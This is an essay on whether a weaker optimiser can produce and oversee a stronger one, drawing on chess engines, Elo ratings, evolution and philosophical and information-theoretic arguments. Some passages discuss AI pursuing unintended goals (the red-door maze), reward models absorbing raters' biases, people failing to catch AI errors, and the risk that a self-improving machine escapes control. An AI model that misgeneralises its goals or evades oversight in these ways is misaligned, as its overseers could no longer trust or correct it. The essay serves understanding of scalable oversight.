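# Can a weaker optimiser reliably produce and oversee a stronger one?

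## The question and its terms

The belief that a maker cannot make anything better than itself is old. In 1952 the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby examined it using the case of a chess machine and its designer. The belief now has practical importance in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train systems that do some tasks better than the developers can, and people, or weaker AI systems acting for them, still have to judge the results. Researchers use the name *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let an overseer judge work that it could not judge unaided. Whether a weaker party can produce a stronger one is a separate question from whether it can supervise the stronger one afterwards.

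### A chess player and his engine

Suppose a mediocre chess player writes a chess program, or engine. It looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions using a few rules he wrote (a queen is worth nine pawns, an exposed king is bad) and plays the move that leads to the best score. He loses a game to it, and after he has spent a month improving it, he no longer wins.

Programmers have written programs that play games better than they do. Several admitted this in Adam Treat's forum thread *Authors of chess engines getting crushed by their creations*. Bob Hyatt recalled that in the early 1980s he might win one game in a hundred against his program, Cray Blitz, and that five years later he won none. Another programmer, a middling club player, took his program to the local chess club in 1999 and watched it beat people well above his own level. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical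 Consequences of Automation*, had already reported that learning programs for draughts could become markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

A chess player whose engine is better than he is can still check that every move is legal, because the rules fit on a few pages, and he can see who won. He cannot tell whether the engine's twenty-third move, a quiet pawn push, was any good. He would have played something else, but that is weak evidence against the move, since he is the one who loses. *Playing chess with the devil*, a 2015 blog post, describes a partial solution for a player who cannot tell a won position from a lost one until the game is nearly over. She can have the engine play both sides from that position and see who wins, though the result is only as reliable as the engine's play from there on.

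The player has done one of three jobs, *making*, which means producing a system with some ability. *Specifying* means saying what the system should do, in a form that can guide its construction. *Overseeing* means judging the system's work and deciding whether to accept, reward or correct it. The person or system that does this is the *overseer*.

A person can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others. The amateur can make the engine but cannot oversee its moves. A grandmaster who has never written code can find the flaws in a weak engine's play but could not build one. The laws of chess specified what counts as winning long before anyone could make a machine that won. Someone can also make a machine successfully but specify its goal badly. Suppose the amateur wanted a practice partner for his ten-year-old daughter but specified only that the engine should win. An engine that beats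 her in fifteen moves meets that specification without giving her useful practice. Wiener warned that a machine that learns strategy from war games with badly chosen rules for victory may win on points at the cost of national survival. He also complained that people took a machine's human origin as a guarantee that it would stay under human control, which meant they were inferring success at overseeing from success at making.

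The amateur can succeed despite his ignorance because chess games have definite results. An optimiser's *selection signal* is whatever determines which candidates it keeps, such as survival, a win, a passed test or a judge's rating. *Ground truth* is the correct answer or real outcome, fixed independently of the overseer's opinion. When the amateur keeps the version of his engine that wins more games, his selection signal is ground truth. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines in the world, also present new releases by their match results, so nobody has to certify the individual moves. In test matches against version 18, version 19 won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

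If the amateur had instead scored the moves in each game by how much he liked them, the selection signal would have been his own opinion, and the engine would have drifted towards moves that mediocre players admire. This would be silly in chess, but for a long legal argument or a treatment plan for a rare disease, somebody's opinion may be the only signal available in time.

### Optimisers, and what makes one stronger

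An *optimiser* is a process that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score better by some criterion. The engine is an optimiser because it searches among moves. The amateur was one too while he tried out scoring rules and kept the ones that won. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for systems that search internally and explicitly represent their objective. Its example of something that isn't an optimiser is a bottle cap. A designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search. The broader definition also includes natural selection, which has no explicitly represented objective.

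*The ground of optimization* gives a rival definition, based on a closed system that contains both the thing being optimised and whatever optimises it. This may suit other purposes, but it makes it awkward to ask whether a maker was weaker than its product, because both are parts of the same system.

One optimiser is *stronger* than another, and the other *weaker*, if it is better at a stated task with stated resources. Resources include time, computation, tools and the number of copies at work. The words have no definite meaning unless the task and the resources are specified.

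A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers better than any mathematician, so it is stronger at multiplication. It follows a fixed procedure and does not compare candidate solutions, so it is not an optimiser, and it cannot design calculators. It is therefore common, and fairly easy, to make something that is stronger than its maker at a particular task, and this need not involve any search.

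A committee of seven club players who each propose a move and then vote counts as an optimiser, with the vote as its criterion. Whether it is stronger than its members depends partly on time. With a day for each move, it will probably catch blunders that any one of them would miss, but in a five-minute game it would run out of time during the opening. Extra members also add little if all seven tend to overlook the same kind of threat.

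Which of two optimisers is stronger can also depend on the time available. Suppose an expert reads one contract an hour carefully and a novice skims fifty. The expert is stronger when a company's future depends on a single contract. But if the task is to find, within eight hours, the one contract in four hundred that mentions a certain supplier, the novice is stronger, because the novice can get through the whole pile while the expert reads eight contracts. Wiener saw that speed also affects supervision, since a machine no more intelligent than its operator may still act so fast that the operator's criticism arrives far too late to matter.

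Calling one optimiser stronger than another without naming the task is especially risky when either is an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some tasks that look simple.

One attempt at a general measure, *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes ranking all possible outcomes by the optimiser's own preferences and counting those that rank at least as high as the outcome it achieved. The smaller the share of outcomes that rank this high, such as one in a million, the stronger the optimisation. Ranking and counting all the outcomes is feasible for a toy problem but much harder for running a hospital. The count also doesn't account for how much time and computation the optimiser used.

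### Elo ratings

Chess has a more practical measure, which AI researchers have borrowed. An *Elo rating*, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a skill score in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. More exactly, it predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is close to

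E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

a formula that appears in FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* (FIDE is the international chess federation). A lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. At 400 points the formula gives 0.91, and the official table in the rating regulations that FIDE (2023) approved has 0.92, so the weaker player can expect about eight points from a hundred games. Stockfish 19's gain over its predecessor was up to 44 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.56.

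After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 20, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains about 15 points, because their expected score was only 0.24. Ratings that are too low therefore tend to rise until expected scores match actual results.

Chess ratings are tied to the resources the players had. FIDE rates a game only if both players have enough time, which means at least two hours each when either is rated 2400 or higher. The volunteers who run the CCRL (2025) engine lists set a time limit for a named processor. Their December 2025 list for Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, rated the engine Torch at 4090. The highest human rating in ordinary chess is 2882. The difference between these two ratings is not meaningful, because ratings compare players only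 within the pool in which they earned them.

Even within a pool of players, ratings predict results only approximately. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) recounts his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments, in which results did not follow FIDE's table. Hyatt recalls that he and Cray Blitz had about the same rating in the years when he was winning one game in a hundred against it. Draws could account for some of that. Otherwise, ratings earned against many opponents predicted the results of this pairing very badly.

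In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) gives Elo scores to overseers and the systems they oversee, and relates those scores to general ability. When the overseen system was 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of success in a debate game and 9.4% in a game called Wargames. An overseer therefore cannot judge its chance of success from the gap in general ability alone, because that chance also depends on the task.

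### Reliable ability and reliable goals

"Reliably" producing a stronger optimiser can mean dependably producing one that is more capable, or dependably producing one that pursues what its maker intended. Here, *goal reliability* refers to the second meaning. A single training run can achieve either one without the other.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A designer rewards an artificial agent for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things therefore earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object. In the latter case, its ability has carried over to the new maze but the goal has not. This thought experiment doesn't show how often this happens, but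 it shows that a perfect training score is compatible with either goal.

The designers' intention can get lost in two places. The *outer alignment* problem is the gap between what the designers want and the objective they specify, as in the example of the engine for the ten-year-old. The *inner alignment* problem is the gap between the specified objective and the one that the trained system pursues, if it pursues any, as in the example of the red door.

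A weak maker can also fix a lack of ability more easily than a wrong goal. If only one in twenty of the amateur's changes improves his engine, he can play all twenty versions against the old one and keep the best. A trustworthy test makes his unreliable process fairly reliable. A similar test for goals would need a maze with blue doors, and a designer who never noticed that all the doors were red is unlikely to think of including one.

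### How developers make current models

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for turning an input and those numbers into an output. In *pretraining*, developers feed it an enormous amount of text and have it predict each fragment from the ones before. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction was. *Gradient descent* then calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and makes those changes. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, gives gradient descent as a common example of the optimiser that shapes a model. After many repetitions, the network can write grammatical prose, recall facts and solve problems. Gradient descent can't do any of these things itself, but the training text was written by millions of people who could.

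Further training follows, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques used at this stage. In one of them, *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For some tasks the score comes from ground truth or something close to it, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum matches the known answer.

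There is no such check for a helpful letter or sound advice, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. Because collecting a human opinion on every attempt would be too slow, they train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and then train the main model to score well with it. The selection signal is then a prediction of human opinion. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model learns that preference and passes it on to the main model.

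*Distillation* means training one model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. The training of the chess engine Stockfish closely parallels this. Its developers train a small, fast network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network from another engine project, Leela. Distillation is the easy case because the teacher is usually stronger than the student.

Supervision by a less able party became a practical matter with human rating, which works well while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a potential dependency trap, in which people most want AI help where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgement to be confident that the help is sound. In one of the paper's experiments, people read long answers by GPT-4, a 2023 model, and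 then researched the claims online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the failure was in the human checking, and there is little reason to think that people have become better at it.

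## The argument that a maker cannot exceed itself

An amateur chess player can write an engine that beats him, so people can make things that exceed them at some tasks. Many who accept this about chess still doubt it about intelligence in general. *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, by the writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, describes the everyday form of this doubt. Puppets can't breathe and statues don't reproduce, so it is hard to see where the extra intelligence would come from if people built minds greater than their own. Three versions of the argument try to make this precise in terms of causes, instructions and information, and a more recent, related argument concerns search. All four fail as general arguments, though each contains something true.

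### Causes

In *Meditations* (1641), Descartes tried to prove that God exists. He reasoned that his idea of God represented more reality than he himself had, so something greater than him must have caused it. This reasoning depends on a principle about causes, which gives an argument with three premises when applied to makers.

1. *A total cause contains at least as much reality as its effect.* Descartes thought this obvious, because a cause could not give an effect what it did not have. He inferred that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect. Critics, mainly Marin Mersenne, objected that sun, rain and earth are lifeless and yet produce flies and plants. Descartes, in *Objections I and II, and Replies*, answered that animals lack reason, so lifeless bodies already have any perfection that animals have. If animals did have some further perfection, he added, then sun, rain and earth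 could not be their complete cause. No example could refute a principle defended in this way, because anyone who found a surprising effect would just have to lengthen the list of causes.

2. *Ability is a kind of reality.* Descartes ranked reality very coarsely. God, an infinite substance, has more of it than a finite substance such as a stone or a person, and a finite substance has more than its properties, such as shape or motion. On this ranking a club player and a world champion are level, since both are finite substances and skill at chess is only a property of each. Descartes came closer to ability when he discussed the idea of a very intricate machine. The intricacy of the idea, he thought, must come from the knowledge of the artisan or of someone who taught him. But the amateur's idea of his engine is not very intricate. He planned to look ahead, score the positions and choose the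 best, and he had all of that in his head before he started.

3. *The maker is the total cause of what it makes.* Even someone who accepts everything else in the argument should reject this. The engine's strength also depends on a processor that examines positions far faster than the amateur can, on the rules of chess, and on the results of the games that he used to choose between versions. If all of these belong to the cause, then the cause may well contain as much as the effect. But the amateur is then only one part of the cause, and the principle implies nothing about that part alone.

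### Instructions

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that had not yet been built when Lovelace wrote about it (see the notebook *Ada Lovelace*, 2012). To guard against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do, she wrote in *Notes by the Translator* (1843) that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Her remark is the first premise of a second argument, though she did not draw its conclusion.

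1. *A machine does only what its makers know how to order it to do.* Turing (1950) replied that people can order a machine to follow a procedure without knowing where the procedure leads. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to overlook this, because they assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to study its answers and then predict its reply to a new number. He had ordered every step of that program. Lovelace's remark is therefore true of the steps, but it doesn't follow that the makers know the results.

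2. *Makers can order only as much skill as they have.* They can also order a search for skill that they lack. Turing gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone with no idea of the answer can start at 51, check each number in turn and reach 81 on the thirty-first try. This person only has to recognise a right answer.

Turing wanted to produce a thinking machine by a similar search. An experimenter would build a simple "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, and then try a different one. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker, since an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. He expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what happened inside the pupil. However,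 the experimenter decides which machines to keep, so a machine whose merits the experimenter cannot recognise has no better chance of being kept than a bad one.

Ashby's chess machine of 1952 avoids this dependence on the designer's judgement. Ashby stipulated that the machine may look no further ahead than its designer can, so it has to win by judging positions better. He compared the designer to a mediocre player who wants his son to become a champion. If the father teaches the boy his own rules of thumb and corrects him whenever he departs from them, the boy will end up playing like his father. The father would do better to teach him how the pieces move, send him out to play a great many games, and let him keep whatever methods win.

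The machine assembles rules of play from random material instead of relying on a boy's ideas. Most of these rules are absurd, such as advancing the rook's pawn whenever the opponent castles. The machine plays games by them, keeps the ones that lead to wins, and breaks up the ones that lead to losses to form new ones. The designer has to supply the laws of chess, a way of telling who won, and the procedure for keeping rules or breaking them up, all of which a poor player can supply.

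Learning from results alone would be slow, because a defeat doesn't show which rule caused it. Turing noticed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A chess game has three possible results, so each result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The results of ten thousand games therefore carry less than two kilobytes, about as much as a page of text. A machine that also learned from its opponents' moves could get more information from each game.

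The engineer Julian Bigelow objected that a random source adds no information, so it could not make the machine better than its designer. Ashby answered that the random source only has to supply a variety of rules, including some the designer would never have thought of, and that selection by results picks out the ones that win. Bigelow was right that noise adds no information, and a machine that assembled rules at random without ever playing a game would never get better at chess. But the results of games do carry information about which rules win, and that information doesn't come from the designer. The objection therefore works only against a machine that also selects its rules at random.

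### Is there a minimum?

Perhaps a maker can be less able than its product but still needs some minimum of ability or complexity. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can make machines at least as complex as themselves. Machines below it can make only simpler ones, as a lathe makes parts much simpler than itself.

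Von Neumann's argument uses a machine with three parts. One part builds whatever a coded description specifies, and another copies descriptions. The third, a controller, starts the building, then has the description copied and puts the copy into the new machine. If the description is of the machine itself, the machine builds a working duplicate that can do the same. If the description also includes an extra device, the new machine is more complicated than the three parts that built it.

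This removes a mechanical obstacle, but the additional device still has to get into the description. An engineer might write it in, in which case the extra complexity comes from the engineer. Alternatively, random copying errors could alter the description while selection preserves the useful changes, as in natural selection, and nobody would have to understand the device beforehand. Greater complexity also does not guarantee greater ability, since a machine can be more complex than its parent only because it carries a useless extra part.

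Turing compared minds to atomic piles. When a neutron enters a pile below the critical size, the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough pile it keeps growing. He thought that most human minds produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few respond with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be like those few. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

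Kelly proposes that a mind must be above some threshold of intelligence to invent a mind greater than its own. A frog could not do it and a chimpanzee probably couldn't, so he thinks people are being hopeful when they assume that they are above the threshold. When he wrote, he found the evidence bleak, and the only promising sign was the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That assessment is badly out of date. The essay also contains a better reason to doubt the threshold, which is that Kelly's main example of a lesser thing producing a greater one is evolution. Unlike a frog, evolution has no intelligence at all, but it can generate millions of variants and keep the best.

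In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that this machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow as each improvement led to more. Good starts with a machine that people have made and that already exceeds them, so he assumes the old argument about makers is wrong rather than trying to refute it.

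Good's next step is reasonable. If the machine was the best that people could design, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on itself. But the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability, the second adds 5, the third 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this, and Good's definition does not guarantee them. He also predicted that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Being good at designing machines does not make it docile.

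### Information

Bigelow's worry about randomness leads to the most mathematical version of the argument. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the information in an uncertain outcome X by its entropy,

H(X) = average of log₂(1/P(x)),

where P(x) is the probability of the outcome x. The roll of a fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. If someone reports only whether the number was even, 1 bit is left. In general, for any fixed function f of a discrete outcome,

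H(f(X)) ≤ H(X),

because a function can merge different outcomes into one but cannot split one outcome into several.

Algorithmic information theory uses a different measure, which applies to a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Someone who has that program can add the program for f to it and get a program that outputs f(x), so

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

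where c is a constant that does not depend on x. Computation can therefore add no more than roughly the length of the program that does the computing. An argument against makers can start from these results.

1. *Running a fixed program on given data adds no information, apart from the length of the program.* There is no objection to this. It is a theorem for both measures.

2. *A player's skill is information in this sense.* A table of perfect moves for noughts and crosses is a counterexample, since it can greatly improve a player while adding no information.

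3. *All the information in a machine comes from its maker.* Ashby's machine gets some of its information from the results of games. A language model gets a great deal from text that its developers did not write.

A program can compute the table for noughts and crosses by starting with the finished boards and labelling each as a win for one side or a draw. For each board one move from the end, it then records the move that leads to the best result for the player whose turn it is. It repeats this step back to the empty board until it has covered every position, a procedure called minimax. There are 4,520 reachable positions in which somebody still has to move. If the positions are in a fixed order and each best move takes 4 bits, the table occupies a little over two kilobytes.

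The rules of the game determine every entry in the table, if the program has a fixed way of choosing between equally good moves. Only one table is possible, so its entropy is zero. Its Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed the length of the program that computes it, which can be much shorter than the table. By both measures, the table contains no significant information beyond the rules and a short program.

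Suppose a child who knows only the rules is playing second, and her opponent opens in a corner. Of her eight possible replies, the centre leads to a draw with best play and the other seven lose. If she guesses, she has a seven in eight chance of giving her opponent a winning position. With the table, she can look up each reply and never lose a game. She could have worked out the whole table from the rules, but not in time to use it in the game.

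Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve the puzzle by measuring information relative to an observer with limited computation. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures ignore how long it takes to work something out. This hardly matters for noughts and crosses, because a computer can finish the calculation almost immediately. Minimax for chess is also a short program, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board, and nobody can run it to the end. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has tens of millions of parameters, although the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. Those parameters are useful only to an observer with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could run minimax to the end.

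The new measure begins with an observer who can run programs only up to some time limit T. Among the programs P that predict the data X within that limit, the observer chooses the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives the data, and the second term is the number of further bits needed to specify the data exactly. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term *epiplexity* (short for epistemic complexity), which is the amount of structure this observer can extract. The second term, *time-bounded entropy*, is whatever still looks random to the observer. An observer with plenty of time can predict perfect play using a short program that searches through the game, but one with little time may need a longer program full of patterns and shortcuts. The longer program is the one that plays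 well at practical speeds.

Computation can increase either time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. A good pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string. The string's Shannon entropy is no greater than the seed's, but an observer with limited time and without the seed cannot tell the string from pure noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, which means that this observer finds it highly unpredictable but can learn almost nothing from it.

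They also tested whether computation produces structure that a model can learn, using elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells that are each on or off, where a numbered rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The team took rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted it almost perfectly, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, as if the output were noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity of the data was high. The three rules are equally short and used the same amount of computation, so running a program for longer does not guarantee useful structure. Repeatedly training a model on its own output can even make it worse.

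A learner can also acquire structure that was not in the process that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about murder mysteries. A novelist may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who predicts the murderer's name before the novelist reveals it has to reason from the clues, which takes a skill the novelist may never have used.

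In the corresponding experiment, a table of probabilities determined which of eight symbols would come next in a sequence. Finzi and colleagues showed the network only part of the table. The network learned to use that part and to infer the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the data contained no method for making such inferences. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the network saw all of it or none of it. The researchers think the amount of structure a learner may need can probably exceed the length of the generating program by more than any fixed amount, but they have not proved this.

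Finzi and colleagues caution, though, that epiplexity does not measure ability. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the final board first. Putting the board first made the moves harder to predict and led to higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had seen the board first were much more accurate at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. Structure helps with a task only if it is relevant to that task. Still, the information argument assumes that computation cannot add anything useful, which is false for an observer with limited time.

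### Search

Ashby's reply to Bigelow depends on selection finding good rules among an enormous number of bad ones. A theorem about search seems to cast doubt on this. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is better than any other when one averages over all possible problems, provided that no method looks in the same place twice. This is the *no-free-lunch theorem*. If f is a problem, a is a search method and d is the list of values that the method finds in its first m looks, then the sum

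Σ P(d | f, m, a), taken over all problems f,

is the same for every method a.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box contains a prize or nothing, which gives eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. Whichever boxes the searcher picks, the first contains a prize in four arrangements, and the second contains one in two of the remaining four. Every method therefore finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. A clever plan for choosing the second box makes no difference, because across all eight arrangements, knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in the others.

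*Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) uses the theorem against self-improving AI. It was published by Mind Matters, an outlet that argues for human exceptionalism. The article criticises a program that began with 100 random combinations of mathematical operations, tested them on simple tasks such as telling pictures of cats from pictures of trucks, and bred new candidates from there. The program rediscovered several standard techniques, including neural networks. The programmer Jonathan Bartlett compared a universally good search to a perpetual motion machine, and thought it a mistake to generalise from the problems the program had solved to larger and broader ones.

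Bartlett is right that no search method is good at everything, but the theorem averages over all possible problems, and almost all of those have no pattern. Suppose that in the actual world a box never contains less than the box to its left, and that the four arrangements this allows are equally likely. A searcher who opens the right-hand box first finds a prize there in three of the four, while one who opens the left and middle boxes finds a prize in only two. Chess has structure too. An engine that values a queen at 8.9 pawns plays much like one that values it at 9, so the success of one version is evidence about where to look for the next. Wolpert and Macready also showed in 2005 that the theorem need not apply to self-play, because some methods of finding a champion are better than others even on average over all possible games.

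William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks made a subtler argument in 2009. They accepted that a search can do better than chance, and asked how hard it is to find such a search. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and an assisted one with probability q, they call log₂(q/p) the *active information* that the assistance supplies. For example, if a prize is in one of 1,000 boxes and the searcher may open one, p is 1/1,000. A correct hint that narrows the choice to ten boxes makes q 1/10, so it supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

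According to their principle of "conservation of information", finding a search this good takes at least as much information as the search adds. If a pool of possible searches does no better on average than blind search, which succeeds with probability p, then at most p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more. A larger share would pull the average above p. In the example, at most one search in a hundred is this good, so finding one takes at least 6.6 bits of information, which is as much as the hint provided.

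The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the available searches are, on average, no better than blind search. This is the no-free-lunch assumption again, applied to searches instead of solutions. In a world where similar designs usually perform similarly, making small changes and keeping the improvements beats blind search on a great many problems. That structure isn't part of the maker's ability, whatever explains it. The amateur did not arrange for small changes in a queen's value to have small effects, and he can benefit from this without knowing it.

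Even when a problem has structure, some good designs may be impossible to reach by small steps if every intermediate version of a machine has to work at least as well as the last. Eric Holloway, whom Mind Matters also quotes, uses the example of a word game in which each step changes one letter and has to produce another English word. CAT can become DOG through COT and COG, but there is no such simple route from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. Whether a search gets stuck like this depends on the problem and on whether the search can make larger jumps.

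Holloway also maintains that algorithms cannot generate endless novelty, and cites a proof he published with Marks. The paper's title, *Observation of Unbounded Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms is Unknowable*, suggests a more limited conclusion about what observers can know. In any case, a machine could exceed its maker without endless novelty, because it only needs enough to get past one particular level of ability.

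Only a much weaker form of the old belief holds. To produce something better than itself, an optimiser needs a selection signal that favours better candidates over worse ones, and enough computation to generate the candidates and act on the signal. Neither the source of the signal nor the hardware has to be as capable as the product. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can record who won a game, and the processor that runs the games has no skill at chess until someone gives it a program.

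The signal doesn't have to be very accurate either. Suppose a test picks the better of two engines only 60% of the time. If the amateur runs it 101 times and goes with the majority, he will choose the better engine about 98% of the time, as long as the errors are independent across trials. But if the test is a judge who likes showy sacrifices and therefore picks the worse engine 60% of the time, the amateur will choose the worse engine about 98% of the time by the same method.

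## Evolution as a weak optimiser that produced a stronger one

Natural selection has no foresight or understanding, but it produced people, who can design a bridge before building it. This is a counterexample to the belief that a maker cannot make anything better than itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it this way in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that people can build intelligence without understanding it because evolution did. The example does not show how hard this was or what goals a mind made this way will have.

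### Why selection is not luck

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, recounts three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit those differences. Suppose some hares in a snowy valley are paler than others, foxes catch fewer of the pale ones, and pale hares have pale young. After enough winters, most of the hares will be pale, although nobody intended this. If colour were not heritable, foxes would still catch more of the dark hares, but each generation would start with the same mixture of colours as before.

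Inheritance lets selection build on partial successes, which random guessing cannot do. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that searches for a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space. A random guess therefore has one chance in 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, of being right. A computer that made a billion guesses a second would need tens of trillions of times the age of the universe to find the line.

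Dawkins's program starts with a random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, and keeps the copy that most resembles the target (passage quoted in *weasels clouds and biomorphs part i*, 2009). It then repeats the process with that copy. In one run that Dawkins printed, it reached the target in 43 generations. Even if it made a thousand copies per generation, it examined only 43,000 strings. Once the program has 27 of the 28 characters right, it has only one left to find, whereas someone guessing whole strings at random would have to start from scratch.

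Specifying the line takes 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. Choosing the best of 100 copies supplies at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the program keeps what it gains from each choice. A program that makes 100 copies per generation therefore needs at least roughly 20 generations.

Critics of Dawkins's weasel program object that he wrote the target into it. They are right, so the program is not an example of a maker producing something stronger than itself. It can only find a line that Dawkins had already typed in. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1* replies that he meant only to show how cumulative selection differs from selection in a single step. Salvo's *The Weasel Program* quotes Dawkins himself calling the model misleading because evolution has no distant target. Its better objection is that natural selection tends to eliminate anything that doesn't work, and almost every string on the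 way to the line is gibberish.

Selection can work without a target only if the intermediate stages are useful in themselves, as they are in the evolution of the eye. A patch of light-sensitive cells can detect a passing shadow. If the patch sits in a shallow pit, it can also detect roughly which side the shadow is on, and a deeper pit with a narrower opening gives a sharper image. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled this sequence and found that a light-sensitive spot could become a camera eye in a few hundred thousand years, on assumptions about mutation and selection that the blog post *Once again* calls conservative. An animal that sees slightly better is slightly more likely to survive, so nothing has to compare its eye with a finished one. The search succeeds because similar eyes usually see about equally well. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible problems,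 most of which lack this kind of structure.

### In what sense selection is weaker

Natural selection is a weaker optimiser than people only for some tasks and some amounts of time. Each of its trials takes a generation, so it could not be used to plan tomorrow's hunt, and people are far stronger at most tasks with a deadline of a day or even a century. But over a billion years, selection produced wings, livers and brains, while no engineer can make a living mouse from raw chemicals.

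Evolution also had vast resources. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells and 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, and that the world's animals have at most about 10²⁵ neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Even a century of hardware progress at the rate typical then would not have closed the gap.

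Much of this effort had nothing to do with intelligence. A great deal of it went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. A cleverer brain could also be a disadvantage if it used too much energy or took too long to mature. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid many of these inefficiencies, but could not say whether that would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Developers of current AI models have mostly avoided the problem by using gradient descent, which does not depend on lucky mutations.

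Selection may also have improved as an optimiser. Watson (2017), in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, gives the example of an animal whose four legs vary in length independently. Becoming taller then takes several mutations, and the animal may be lopsided in the meantime. If past selection has linked the legs, one mutation can lengthen all of them. Watson's computer models suggest that selection adjusts the connections between genes much as training adjusts the connections in a neural network, so that useful combinations of changes become more likely. This requires no foresight, but it means the process that produced human brains was probably a better optimiser than the one that acted on the first cells.

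### How much information selection can store

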